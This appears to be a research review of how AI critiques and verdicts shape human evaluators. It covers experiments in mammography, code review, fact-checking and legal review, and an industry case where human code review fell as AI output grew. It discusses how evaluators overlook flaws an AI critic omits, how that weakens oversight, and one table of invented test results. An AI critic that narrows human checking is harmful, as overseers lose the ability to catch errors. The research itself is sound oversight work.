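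*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that allow a rough comparison of this kind. In one, the researchers showed 24 volunteers what a particular tumour looked like and had them search unmarked mammograms for it. Another 24 people did the same task with a red box on some images. The researchers told them that the box would probably surround any tumour but could be missing or in the wrong place. In the main condition, 100 of 5,000 images contained a tumour. The box surrounded 60 of the tumours, appeared elsewhere on the image for 20, and was absent for the other 20.

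| Situation | Tumours missed when half of the images had one | Tumours missed when 2% had one |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without boxes | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the tumour | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When tumours were rare, people with the boxes missed 11.5% of them overall, slightly more than the 10.2% that people without boxes missed. The boxes mostly changed which tumours people missed. People with the boxes also cleared healthy, unmarked images in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for healthy images in the experiment without boxes.

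Some of this haste was sensible, because only 1 in 188 unmarked images contained a tumour, compared with 1 in 50 overall. The two experiments also used different people, and those shown boxes saw five times as many images in the rare-tumour condition, so practice or boredom could explain part of the difference.

When participants had to look for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, a misplaced box did more harm than a missing one, the reverse of the result for a single kind of rare tumour. When masses were rare, participants missed 20.0% of cancers in an experiment without boxes. In an experiment with boxes, they missed 16.3% of cancers on unmarked images and 24.4% when the box was in the wrong place. When masses were common, they missed 8.5% in the experiment without boxes and, in the one with boxes, 13.5% on unmarked images and 24.8% when the box was in the wrong place.

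As in the mammography studies, the misplaced box is the closer parallel to a critique. But it is also a false claim, so these experiments can't separate the effect of a narrowed search from the effect of believing that claim.

Software marks don't always shorten a search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study in which people reading bowel scans noticed polyps sooner with the marks but spent longer on the scans. They may have spent the extra time on the marks and not on the rest of the scan.

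### Comments on code

The best evidence against narrowing comes from code review, a task much more like judging AI-written code. Developers usually review one another's changes before accepting them, and a reviewer can often see a colleague's earlier comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) used a controlled experiment with 85 developers to test whether such comments bias the next reviewer. A comment about a bug reminded reviewers of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, and it did not change their chances of finding other types of bug.

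An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Even if the developers had been split into just two equal groups, it would have reliably detected only a drop of nearly 30 percentage points or more in the share who found a bug, for example from 50% to 22%. A colleague's comment also doesn't look like a complete review, so the next reviewer has little reason to treat the rest of the code as checked. An AI critique that ends in a verdict looks more like a complete review.

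### When the form sets the agenda

In US courts, a creditor can win a default judgment when the person it sues doesn't respond, but court staff are still supposed to check that the case meets the legal requirements. At the Los Angeles court that handles these cases, research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant for this work on 66 law students with 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

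A random half of the students worked without AI. The others saw a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each part of each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the case files. Those with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster.

The assisted students didn't miss more defects overall. Each group had 89 defects to find across all its reviews. The published rates work out to 67 found by the unaided students and 75 by the assisted students, a difference that could be due to chance. The assisted students found fewer defects on only one of the seven requirements, the debtor's address, where they found 12 of 19 and the unaided students found 13.

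Worledge and colleagues report no separate detection rate for defects that the assistant failed to flag, so this does not settle what happened to them. Their result for cases where the assistant was wrong combines defects that it passed with sound requirements that it wrongly flagged. Assisted students caught most of these mistakes, but slightly fewer than unaided students who reviewed the same cases.

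The form probably limited any narrowing. Both groups had to decide on every requirement, so students with the assistant couldn't stop at the ones it flagged. But the trial can't show how much the form helped, because both groups used it. The trial also couldn't detect whether students overlooked problems outside the seven requirements, and evaluators judging an essay or a chatbot's answer have no legal code from which to draw up a complete list.

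The quotations may have narrowed the search within each requirement. The assistant saved students 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that take a search through several pages, but only 7% on one where the evidence is usually in one place. The assisted students were probably reading the quoted passage instead of searching the file. Their accuracy on those four requirements rose, so the shortcut helped on average. But a reviewer who checks a date only on the quoted page could miss a conflicting date on another page.

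### From a list of flaws to a score

A shared critique can also influence how evaluators turn a list of flaws into a score, even when it contains no score itself. In the small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people gave a conference paper nearly identical ratings after reading the same ChatGPT critique, from which the researchers had deliberately left out any rating. The researchers suggest that a detailed list with many strengths and many weaknesses moved all four towards a borderline score.

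Two of the four evaluators rated the paper without opening it. The other two opened it and both gave it a 5, so consulting the paper did not visibly reduce the critique's influence, though two people are far too few to tell. The proposed procedure asks people to note important omissions from the critique, which they can't do without reading the paper. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review.

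The same list can still support very different scores. When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. When they gave it the text of a human review that had rated the paper 3, it inferred a 6. A list of true flaws doesn't show how much each one matters, so severity labels can have a large effect. If the critic calls the crash "major" and the evaluator has no other standard, the label may influence her score more than the crash itself.

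### A two-flaw test

The omission arm of the trial described earlier, in which the critique mentions the crash but not the mixed-up years, measures narrowing directly. A developer can learn more by also running the reverse, in which the critique mentions only the years, because narrowing may depend on which flaw the critic reports. After reading about a trivial flaw, an evaluator may assume the rest of the code is sound, while a serious one may be enough for them to reach a verdict and stop looking. The table gives invented results for a test on many functions with two flaws of these kinds.

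| Group | Evaluators who report the crash | Evaluators who report the year flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60% | 40% |
| Critique with the crash only | 95% | 25% |
| Critique with the year flaw only | 45% | 90% |

Each critique lowers detection of the flaw it omits by 15 percentage points. Evaluators still find more flaws in total, averaging 1.2 with the crash-only critique and 1.35 with the year-only critique, compared with 1.0 without a critique.

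The aim is to learn what people do after finding one flaw, but the comparison has to include everyone in each group, even those who missed the crash. The people who find the crash unaided are the better programmers, and they are also more likely to find the year flaw. Comparing only them with all the evaluators who read about the crash in a critique would exaggerate the narrowing.

Adding a group that sees the message "No flaws found" would help separate the effect of general trust in the critic from the effect of confirming a listed flaw. If that group finds the year flaw as rarely as the group with the crash-only critique, general trust may explain the whole effect. If it finds the flaw more often, confirming a listed flaw is probably part of the reason the crash-only group misses the year flaw.

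Evaluators who normally give only a score shouldn't have to list every flaw during the test, because the request would make them search harder. After they have submitted the score and can no longer see the output, the developer can ask which flaws they noticed.

The result will also depend on how common flaws are in the test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Expert readers missed a much higher share of these cancers than when they searched for the same ones in a set where cancer was common. In the single-tumour experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people with boxes missed an unmarked tumour about 16 percentage points more often than people without them when tumours were rare, but only one point more often when half of the images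 had one. A test in which every output has a second flaw could therefore show almost no narrowing even if there would be plenty in ordinary work. The developer should mix the two-flaw outputs with normal ones at a realistic rate.

### Saying what the critic didn't check

A simple remedy is to tell evaluators where the critique may fall short. General warnings have had limited success with images. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about the drawbacks of the computer's marks did little to change how people searched. A stronger warning, which told people not to use the marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when a mark was wrong. When cancers were rarer, it reduced only the false alarms. In every experiment, people still made more errors when the mark was wrong.

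A specific note, such as "This critique does not cover date handling", might work better because it gives the evaluator a specific task, which Skitka's training on omission errors did not. The developer should write the note from an audit of the kinds of flaw the critic misses. The critic is poorly placed to write it because a model that overlooked the dates is unlikely to list them as a gap, just as GPT-4's suggested research questions failed to lead people to its errors. Even with a note from the developer, evaluators may check only the dates, because the note also directs what they look for.

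### Adding a pass without the critique

An evaluator who reads the output before the critique decides for herself what to look for. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for mammography software, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The main worry is that people will skim on the first reading because they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in an experiment that imitated breast screening, described in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*

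The evaluator could instead read the critique first, then hide it and read the output again, knowing that she was looking for flaws the critic had missed. However, she might believe she had already read everything, so the second reading needs some structure. For the payments function, the form could require a separate answer on each thing the user asked for: whether the code opens the file, selects the right month, selects the right year and calculates the average. Somebody should write these questions from the user's request before seeing the critique, or the questions will have the same gaps as the critique.

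### Combining critiques with different scopes

A developer could also run several critics with different instructions, for example one that looks for crashes, one that compares the code with the request and one that tests unusual dates. This increases the number of flaws on the list. But models often make the same mistakes, so the critics may all miss the same flaw even when their instructions cover it. A longer list also takes more time to check and may look more complete, so evaluators could search even less for flaws it omits.

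If several people judge each output, giving each of them a different critique would stop one list from shaping every score, but leaving some evaluators unaided should catch more of the flaws that no critic reports. Suppose that two people judge each function independently, with the chances of finding the year flaw shown in the first two rows of the table. At least one of them finds the year flaw 64% of the time if both work unaided, but only 44% of the time if both read the crash-only critique. If one reads it and the other works unaided, they find the year flaw 55% of the time and the crash 98% of the time. Giving the critique to both would raise detection of the crash by less than two percentage points, so a developer who already pays for two evaluators loses very little by keeping it from one of them.

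## Choosing what the evaluator sees and when

Besides listing flaws in the payments function, a critic could give a verdict ("5 out of 7"), its reasoning, its confidence in the verdict, and evidence such as the relevant lines of code. The developer decides which of these the evaluator sees, whether she sees them before or after judging the output herself, and whether she has to write down her reasons. Each choice can change how often she catches the critic's mistakes (q0), how often she is right when the critic is right (q1), and how long she takes.

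### Evidence with and without a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers compared these displays most thoroughly in the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave a verdict. Because its output always had this structure, the researchers could show or hide each part separately.

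The study comprised ten experiments with about 72 crowdworkers in each, and nobody took part in more than one. All groups could search the web. One group checked sentences without AI help, and eight saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It judged 60.5% of them correctly.

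| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% is consistent with the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

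Quotations raised q1 by eight points and did not lower q0. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised q1 by another seven points but cut q0 well below its unaided level. Showing the verdict alone didn't significantly reduce accuracy where the AI was wrong, but showing it with the AI's confidence did, even though the display described that confidence as low. Warnings in several places that the AI's output could mislead did not prevent the drop.

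A likely reason is that a rater who reads a quotation still has to work out what it implies, whereas the AI's reasoning does that for her. Software also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so the AI couldn't invent one, but it still chose which ones to show. For the payments function, the equivalent display would put the user's request beside the line that selects payments, without comment. An evaluator might then notice that the line checks only the month, but the display wouldn't help if the critic had picked a different line.

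The benefit of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the improvement from quotations (p = 0.023) wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

Every kind of help also slowed raters down. Using search results alone took the longest and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%. Using quotations also took much longer than working unaided, and raters still got wrong about a fifth of the sentences that the AI got right.

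Extra pay did not eliminate overreliance. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

### When a verdict is worth showing

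The rates in the table give a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be before its verdict is worth showing. If those rates held at every level of AI accuracy, raters who saw the verdict and reasoning would outperform those who saw only quotations once the AI was right more than 74% of the time. Above about 76%, copying the AI's verdicts would beat both, so showing the verdict and reasoning would be the most accurate option only within a range of about two percentage points.

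The rates would change in practice, because people probably do better on sentences that are easy for the AI. But even with AI help, raters who judged every sentence were less accurate than the AI alone. This supports using a strong critic's verdicts directly and giving evaluators evidence without a verdict on the outputs where the critic is weak.

### What changed with practice

The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, whose unaided fact-checking accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

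This also weakens the earlier finding that quotations raised the accuracy of the combined human and AI verdicts from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters who saw quotations included people from previous experiments, and the researchers compared them with unaided raters from the first wave. When both groups worked in the same later period, the combined verdicts were right 90.5% of the time with quotations and 90.3% without. Much of the original gain may have come from practice.

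A display that suits new evaluators may not suit them months later, and the result could also change when the critic improves. Developers therefore need to repeat the test in both cases, with an unaided group working at the same time.

### Explanations and confidence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people who already see an AI's confidence. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

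On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether or not it was right, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

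The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations did about 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants also got feedback after every review. Replacing the automatic highlights with better ones selected by a researcher made no significant difference.

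The AI's confidence was unusually informative in this study. For each type of review, the AI got eight of 50 wrong, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone who checked only those 25 would have checked all but one of its errors. In the fact-checking experiments, the AI had low confidence in all 280 sentences, so its confidence could do little to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Before showing a critic's confidence, a developer should check that most of the critic's errors come with low confidence.

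### Arguing one side or both

A critique that ends in a verdict usually argues for that verdict. The alternative is to show the evaluator the best case for each side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the two approaches on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problems. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

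The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers measured how often people's trust was misplaced:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | False trust |
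|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% |

False trust falls when people accept fewer wrong answers or more right ones. People who read an argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower because they accepted many more right answers. The measure also depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of the answers had been right and both acceptance rates had stayed the same, false trust in the answer-only group would have been 9%, not 47%. Developers should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, as with q0 and q1.

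Palod and colleagues found the highest false trust in the group shown only the answer, although they write in their introduction that reasoning and explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. People who read arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. A gap of seven points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance, and the main results include no significance tests.

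Other experiments, including the first one by Recchia and colleagues, suggest that seeing both sides makes people more cautious but not more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found no significant difference between explaining one answer and explaining two. They also tried explaining the alternative only when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI's uncertain answers but did not make them more accurate.

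In the fact-checking experiments, the group that saw two opposing outputs had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%. They did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but the outputs didn't help them when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it. The AI had also not been trained to argue both sides, and one with better training might help more. Even then, both arguments about the payments function could fail to mention the mixed-up years.

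Evaluators' opinions are a poor guide to whether they should see a one-sided argument or arguments on both sides. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful most often (83% of the time, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides), but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

### Help before or after the evaluator's judgement

If an evaluator judges the output before seeing the critique, the critique can't influence her first search for problems, and the developer gets a record of her unaided judgement. It is less clear whether this order makes her final judgement more accurate.

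In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next-largest. A critic makes a similar error when it overlooks the worst flaw and reports a lesser one.

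Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers hoped these obstacles, all forms of cognitive forcing, would make people think about the explanation instead of accepting it by habit.

When the AI was wrong, 49% of unaided people picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of those who faced an obstacle. The obstacles, a form of cognitive forcing, prevented some of the harm but less than half of it. Accuracy across all the meals did not differ significantly, at 57% with an obstacle and 56% with an immediate suggestion. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who faced an obstacle were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The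 obstacles seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

The three obstacles didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. A half-minute delay may help as much as a full first judgement, which would take much longer for a program than for a photograph. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more when they had to find the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. Participants tended to like and trust the AI more in the conditions where they performed worse on its wrong answers.

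Later evidence is mixed. Judging first did not protect doctors in the heart-sound trial, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that cognitive forcing makes automation bias worse. Since the benefit to accuracy is uncertain, the strongest reason to collect first judgements is that they provide an independent record. A developer can get this record by collecting them on a random sample of outputs instead of on every output.

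### Asking for a written reason

Requiring a written reason makes the evaluator spend time on each of the critic's claims. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this requirement in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each one, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions cited an invented theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

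All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and half of them also had to write a brief reason for every decision. The students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only made a choice. Their acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (86%, compared with 81%), so the requirement reduced overreliance with no sign of underreliance.

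Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not have the same effect. Of those who did so without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of another group that could accept the whole list with one click. Of those who also had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, though the difference from 31% narrowly missed statistical significance.

Among students who did not accept every suggestion, requiring written reasons raised the median time for eight decisions from about 120 to 297 seconds, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. That is little extra time for a critique with three points, but it would add 11 minutes to one with thirty. The experiment can't show whether writing reasons helped more than the extra time alone would have, or whether students took the request for reasons as a hint that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed,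 far more than in ordinary use, so the size of the effect may differ there.

Many of the reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding" or "not really necessary". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Others rejected it because it didn't suit their argument, and would presumably have accepted an invented theory that did. Tao and colleagues counted both as correct rejections. A developer can distinguish the two by reading a sample of evaluators' reasons, but not from a record of clicks.

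Evaluators should have to give reasons both for accepting and for rejecting the critic's claims, as the students did, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice. This requirement may prevent commission errors but not omission errors, because it applies only to claims the critic makes.

### Matching the display to the work

What evaluators should see, and when, depends on whether the critic is strong (right more often than they are on the outputs they judge) or weak (right less often). It also depends on whether they can check the critic's claims, for example by reading a line of code or a quotation.

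The trial of debt-collection cases shows that displaying verdicts can work well when the assistant is strong and its claims can be checked. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Worledge and colleagues found that students who saw its recommendations, explanations and quotations matched or exceeded the assistant's accuracy on most requirements. Students gained more from adopting right recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones. The trial tested only one display, so hiding the recommendations might have worked better or worse.

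The table applies this evidence to eight situations. Several cells extend results from one kind of evaluator or task to another, as marked in the last column. If a critic is strong on crashes but weak on dates, the developer would need to choose a display for each kind of claim.

| Evaluators | Critic | Claims | What to show and when | Does the choice rest on evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Strong | Checkable | Critique with quotations after the evaluator's own reading, and a written reason for each claim accepted or rejected | No direct evidence. The test of written reasons used students. |
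| Expert | Strong | Hard to check | Critic's score and reasons after the evaluator's own score | Partly. Few teaching experts moved towards false scores, but the trial tested no other order. |
| Expert | Weak | Checkable | No critique, or quotations without a verdict | Partly. Practised fact-checkers did worse with the fullest display, but they were crowdworkers. |
| Expert | Weak | Hard to check | No critique | No direct evidence |
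| Lay | Strong | Checkable | Verdict, reasons and quotations, with a form that covers every requirement | Yes, from a randomised trial with briefly trained law students, but it compared no other display. |
| Lay | Strong | Hard to check | No human judgement of each item. Use the critic's verdicts directly and have experts audit a sample. | Partly. Lay people with GPT-4's answers did no better than copying them, but nobody tested the audit. |
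| Lay | Weak | Checkable | Search results and quotations without a verdict | Yes, from the fact-checking experiments, but the benefit disappeared with practice. |
| Lay | Weak | Hard to check | Arguments for and against, or no critique | Barely. The study was small, and its differences could be due to chance. |

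## Reviewing code with AI assistance

Code review is useful for studying deference because reviewers can often check an AI critic's claims by running the program. Software companies also record who reviewed what, so researchers can compare experimental results with everyday reviews.

Running code can reveal flaws but can't prove there are none. A test compares the program's output for a given input with the known right answer, so it covers only the cases its author thought of. The payments function, for example, gives the right average for any file that covers a single year, so a test on such a file would pass. Security flaws are especially easy to miss because the program usually works as intended until somebody attacks it. Comments can mislead too. If the policy writes "average for the given month and year" above the function, a hurried reviewer may read that as a fact about the code, although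 it only repeats the user's request.

A developer may accept code that an AI wrote, as an evaluator does when she approves the policy's output, or review code with comments from an AI critic. Experiments on accepting code measure whether people notice flaws that nobody has pointed out. Experiments on reviewing with AI comments can also show whether the comments distract reviewers from the rest of the code.

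### Accepting code that an AI wrote

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours to write several short programs in which security mattered. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of solutions without security mistakes on the five tasks they analysed.

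| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code that an attacker could hijack by typing database commands into a form, compared with 7% of the smaller group without it, which was one person. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and corrected for testing five tasks, no single difference was significant, and the combined effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The results suggest that the assistant made code less secure, but the evidence isn't firm.

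On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those who wrote an insecure encryption program, people with the assistant gave its security an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for people without it. People who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. On the folder task, people with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 and people with insecure solutions at 4.0, perhaps because those who knew more about security were also more sceptical.

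One participant's work on the signing task shows how testing can mislead. The assistant's code was missing a line and wouldn't run. The participant used the error message to find and add the line, wrote tests to check that signing worked, and submitted the program. It signed messages correctly but wasn't secure.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small memory-handling mistakes can create serious security flaws. A random half of the students saw suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then read all the programs without knowing which group had written them.

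Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's rate of serious security bugs could plausibly be more than 10% above the other group's, not whether the two rates were equal. They concluded that it could not. They took the 10% margin from medical trials and acknowledged that it is a value judgement. The assisted students also wrote about 13% more code, so the same number of bugs per line would mean more bugs in total.

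In the assisted students' programs, 63% of the bugs were in code they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. We can't tell which code was riskier without knowing how much of each there was. One student's submission matched a suggestion exactly and passed the basic tests, but a very long item name would have made it write past the end of the memory set aside for the text.

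The two experiments' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Perry and colleagues also had inconclusive results on their one task in C, where nobody pasted in the assistant's answer directly. Their other tasks depended more on knowing which library or method is safe, and the assistant often chose a poor one. Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks instead of two hours, which left more time for checking. But only 58 of the 105 people who signed up for that study submitted code, and the dropouts may have left the groups less comparable.

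Codex is long out of date, so these error rates don't describe current assistants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed findings on the quality of code written with newer assistants. Some studies found that AI-written code was harder to maintain, while a controlled experiment found no such problem when other developers later changed the code. Better assistants should make fewer of the mistakes that Perry and colleagues recorded, but a developer who tests only whether the code works will still miss the ones that remain.

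### Reviewing code with AI-written comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 flaws, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, into 12 small programs. They had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, review the programs. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and some from a review listing exactly the inserted flaws, which the researchers had written but presented as the AI's. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own.

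| Average per review (24 of each kind) | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed at the start | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, kept by the reviewer | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who were given ChatGPT's comments reported more problems but didn't find more of the inserted flaws. The median reviewer found 50% of the flaws with or without the comments, although the comments covered 42% of them on average. Most of the extra problems were minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the inserted flaws 2.2 on average and the other problems ChatGPT raised 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious flaws, including a line that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

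ChatGPT's comments identified 42% of the flaws, and reviewers working unaided found about half. If reviewers given the comments had kept all the correct ones and found half of the remaining flaws, they would have found about 71% in total. They found 50%, which suggests that they caught only about one in seven of the flaws ChatGPT missed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments biased reviewers towards the places already marked.

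That conclusion is plausible, but the calculation assumes that the flaws ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If people and ChatGPT tend to find the same easy flaws, unaided reviewers might also have caught only one in seven of the flaws ChatGPT missed, and the comments would have had no narrowing effect. Settling this would require knowing how often unaided reviewers found those flaws, a comparison also missing from the CriticGPT study. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with reviewers finding anywhere from about a third to two thirds of the inserted flaws with ChatGPT's comments, compared with half without them.

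The lines reviewers commented on are further evidence of narrowing. Reviews done without AI help covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments. Some of this overlap is inevitable when several people keep the same comments, and reviewers added an average of 4.7 problems of their own to ChatGPT's. But a team that assigns three people to the same code gets less from the second and third if they all start from the same list. Spadini and colleagues had found no narrowing when the existing comments came from a person.

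Reviewers took longer with either kind of AI review than without one, though the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Even a complete and correct review has to be read and checked against the code. Reviewers' confidence hardly changed, whereas Perry and colleagues' participants became more confident. None of the planted comments was false, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would accept an invented bug.

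### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per developer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, and merging adds them once they pass review. The technology chief and colleagues analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

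The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's own contribution is 1.46 times, because other things at the company also changed. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

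Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

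For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it now handled about 310 in the same time, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before (about 65 instead of 39), so they were not doing less work, but they commented on a smaller share of the total (about 21% instead of 39%). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. A silent approval might mean that the reviewer read the code and agreed with the AI's comments, or that she didn't read it at all.

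But the company still merged 85% of pull requests, down only slightly from 91%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined a little. A manager might take this as proof that review still worked.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

A flawed change leads to a revert only if it passes review, somebody later notices the flaw, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

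revert rate = share of changes with a flaw × share of those that pass review × share of those noticed later × share of those undone

A team's revert rate can stay the same while its code review gets worse. Suppose that 20% of changes have a serious flaw and review lets through 40% of these, so 8% of all changes reach users with a serious flaw. If people later notice a quarter of those and the team reverts half of what it notices, the revert rate is 1%. Now suppose that review lets through 80% of the flawed changes, so 16% of all changes reach users with a serious flaw, but people notice only an eighth of those because fewer people have read the code. If the team still reverts half of what it notices, the revert rate is still 1%.

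Flaws in code can go unnoticed for a long time. The payments function returns a wrong but plausible average, so nobody will revert it until somebody checks the figure by hand. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of the code rose most steeply in the last few months of the data, so flaws in much of the AI-written code had little time to surface.

Teams also often repair a flaw with a new change. The researchers estimated that the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. They found that developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix within a week or two of merging AI-written code, but this analysis could not link a fix to the code it repaired and missed fixes by anyone else.

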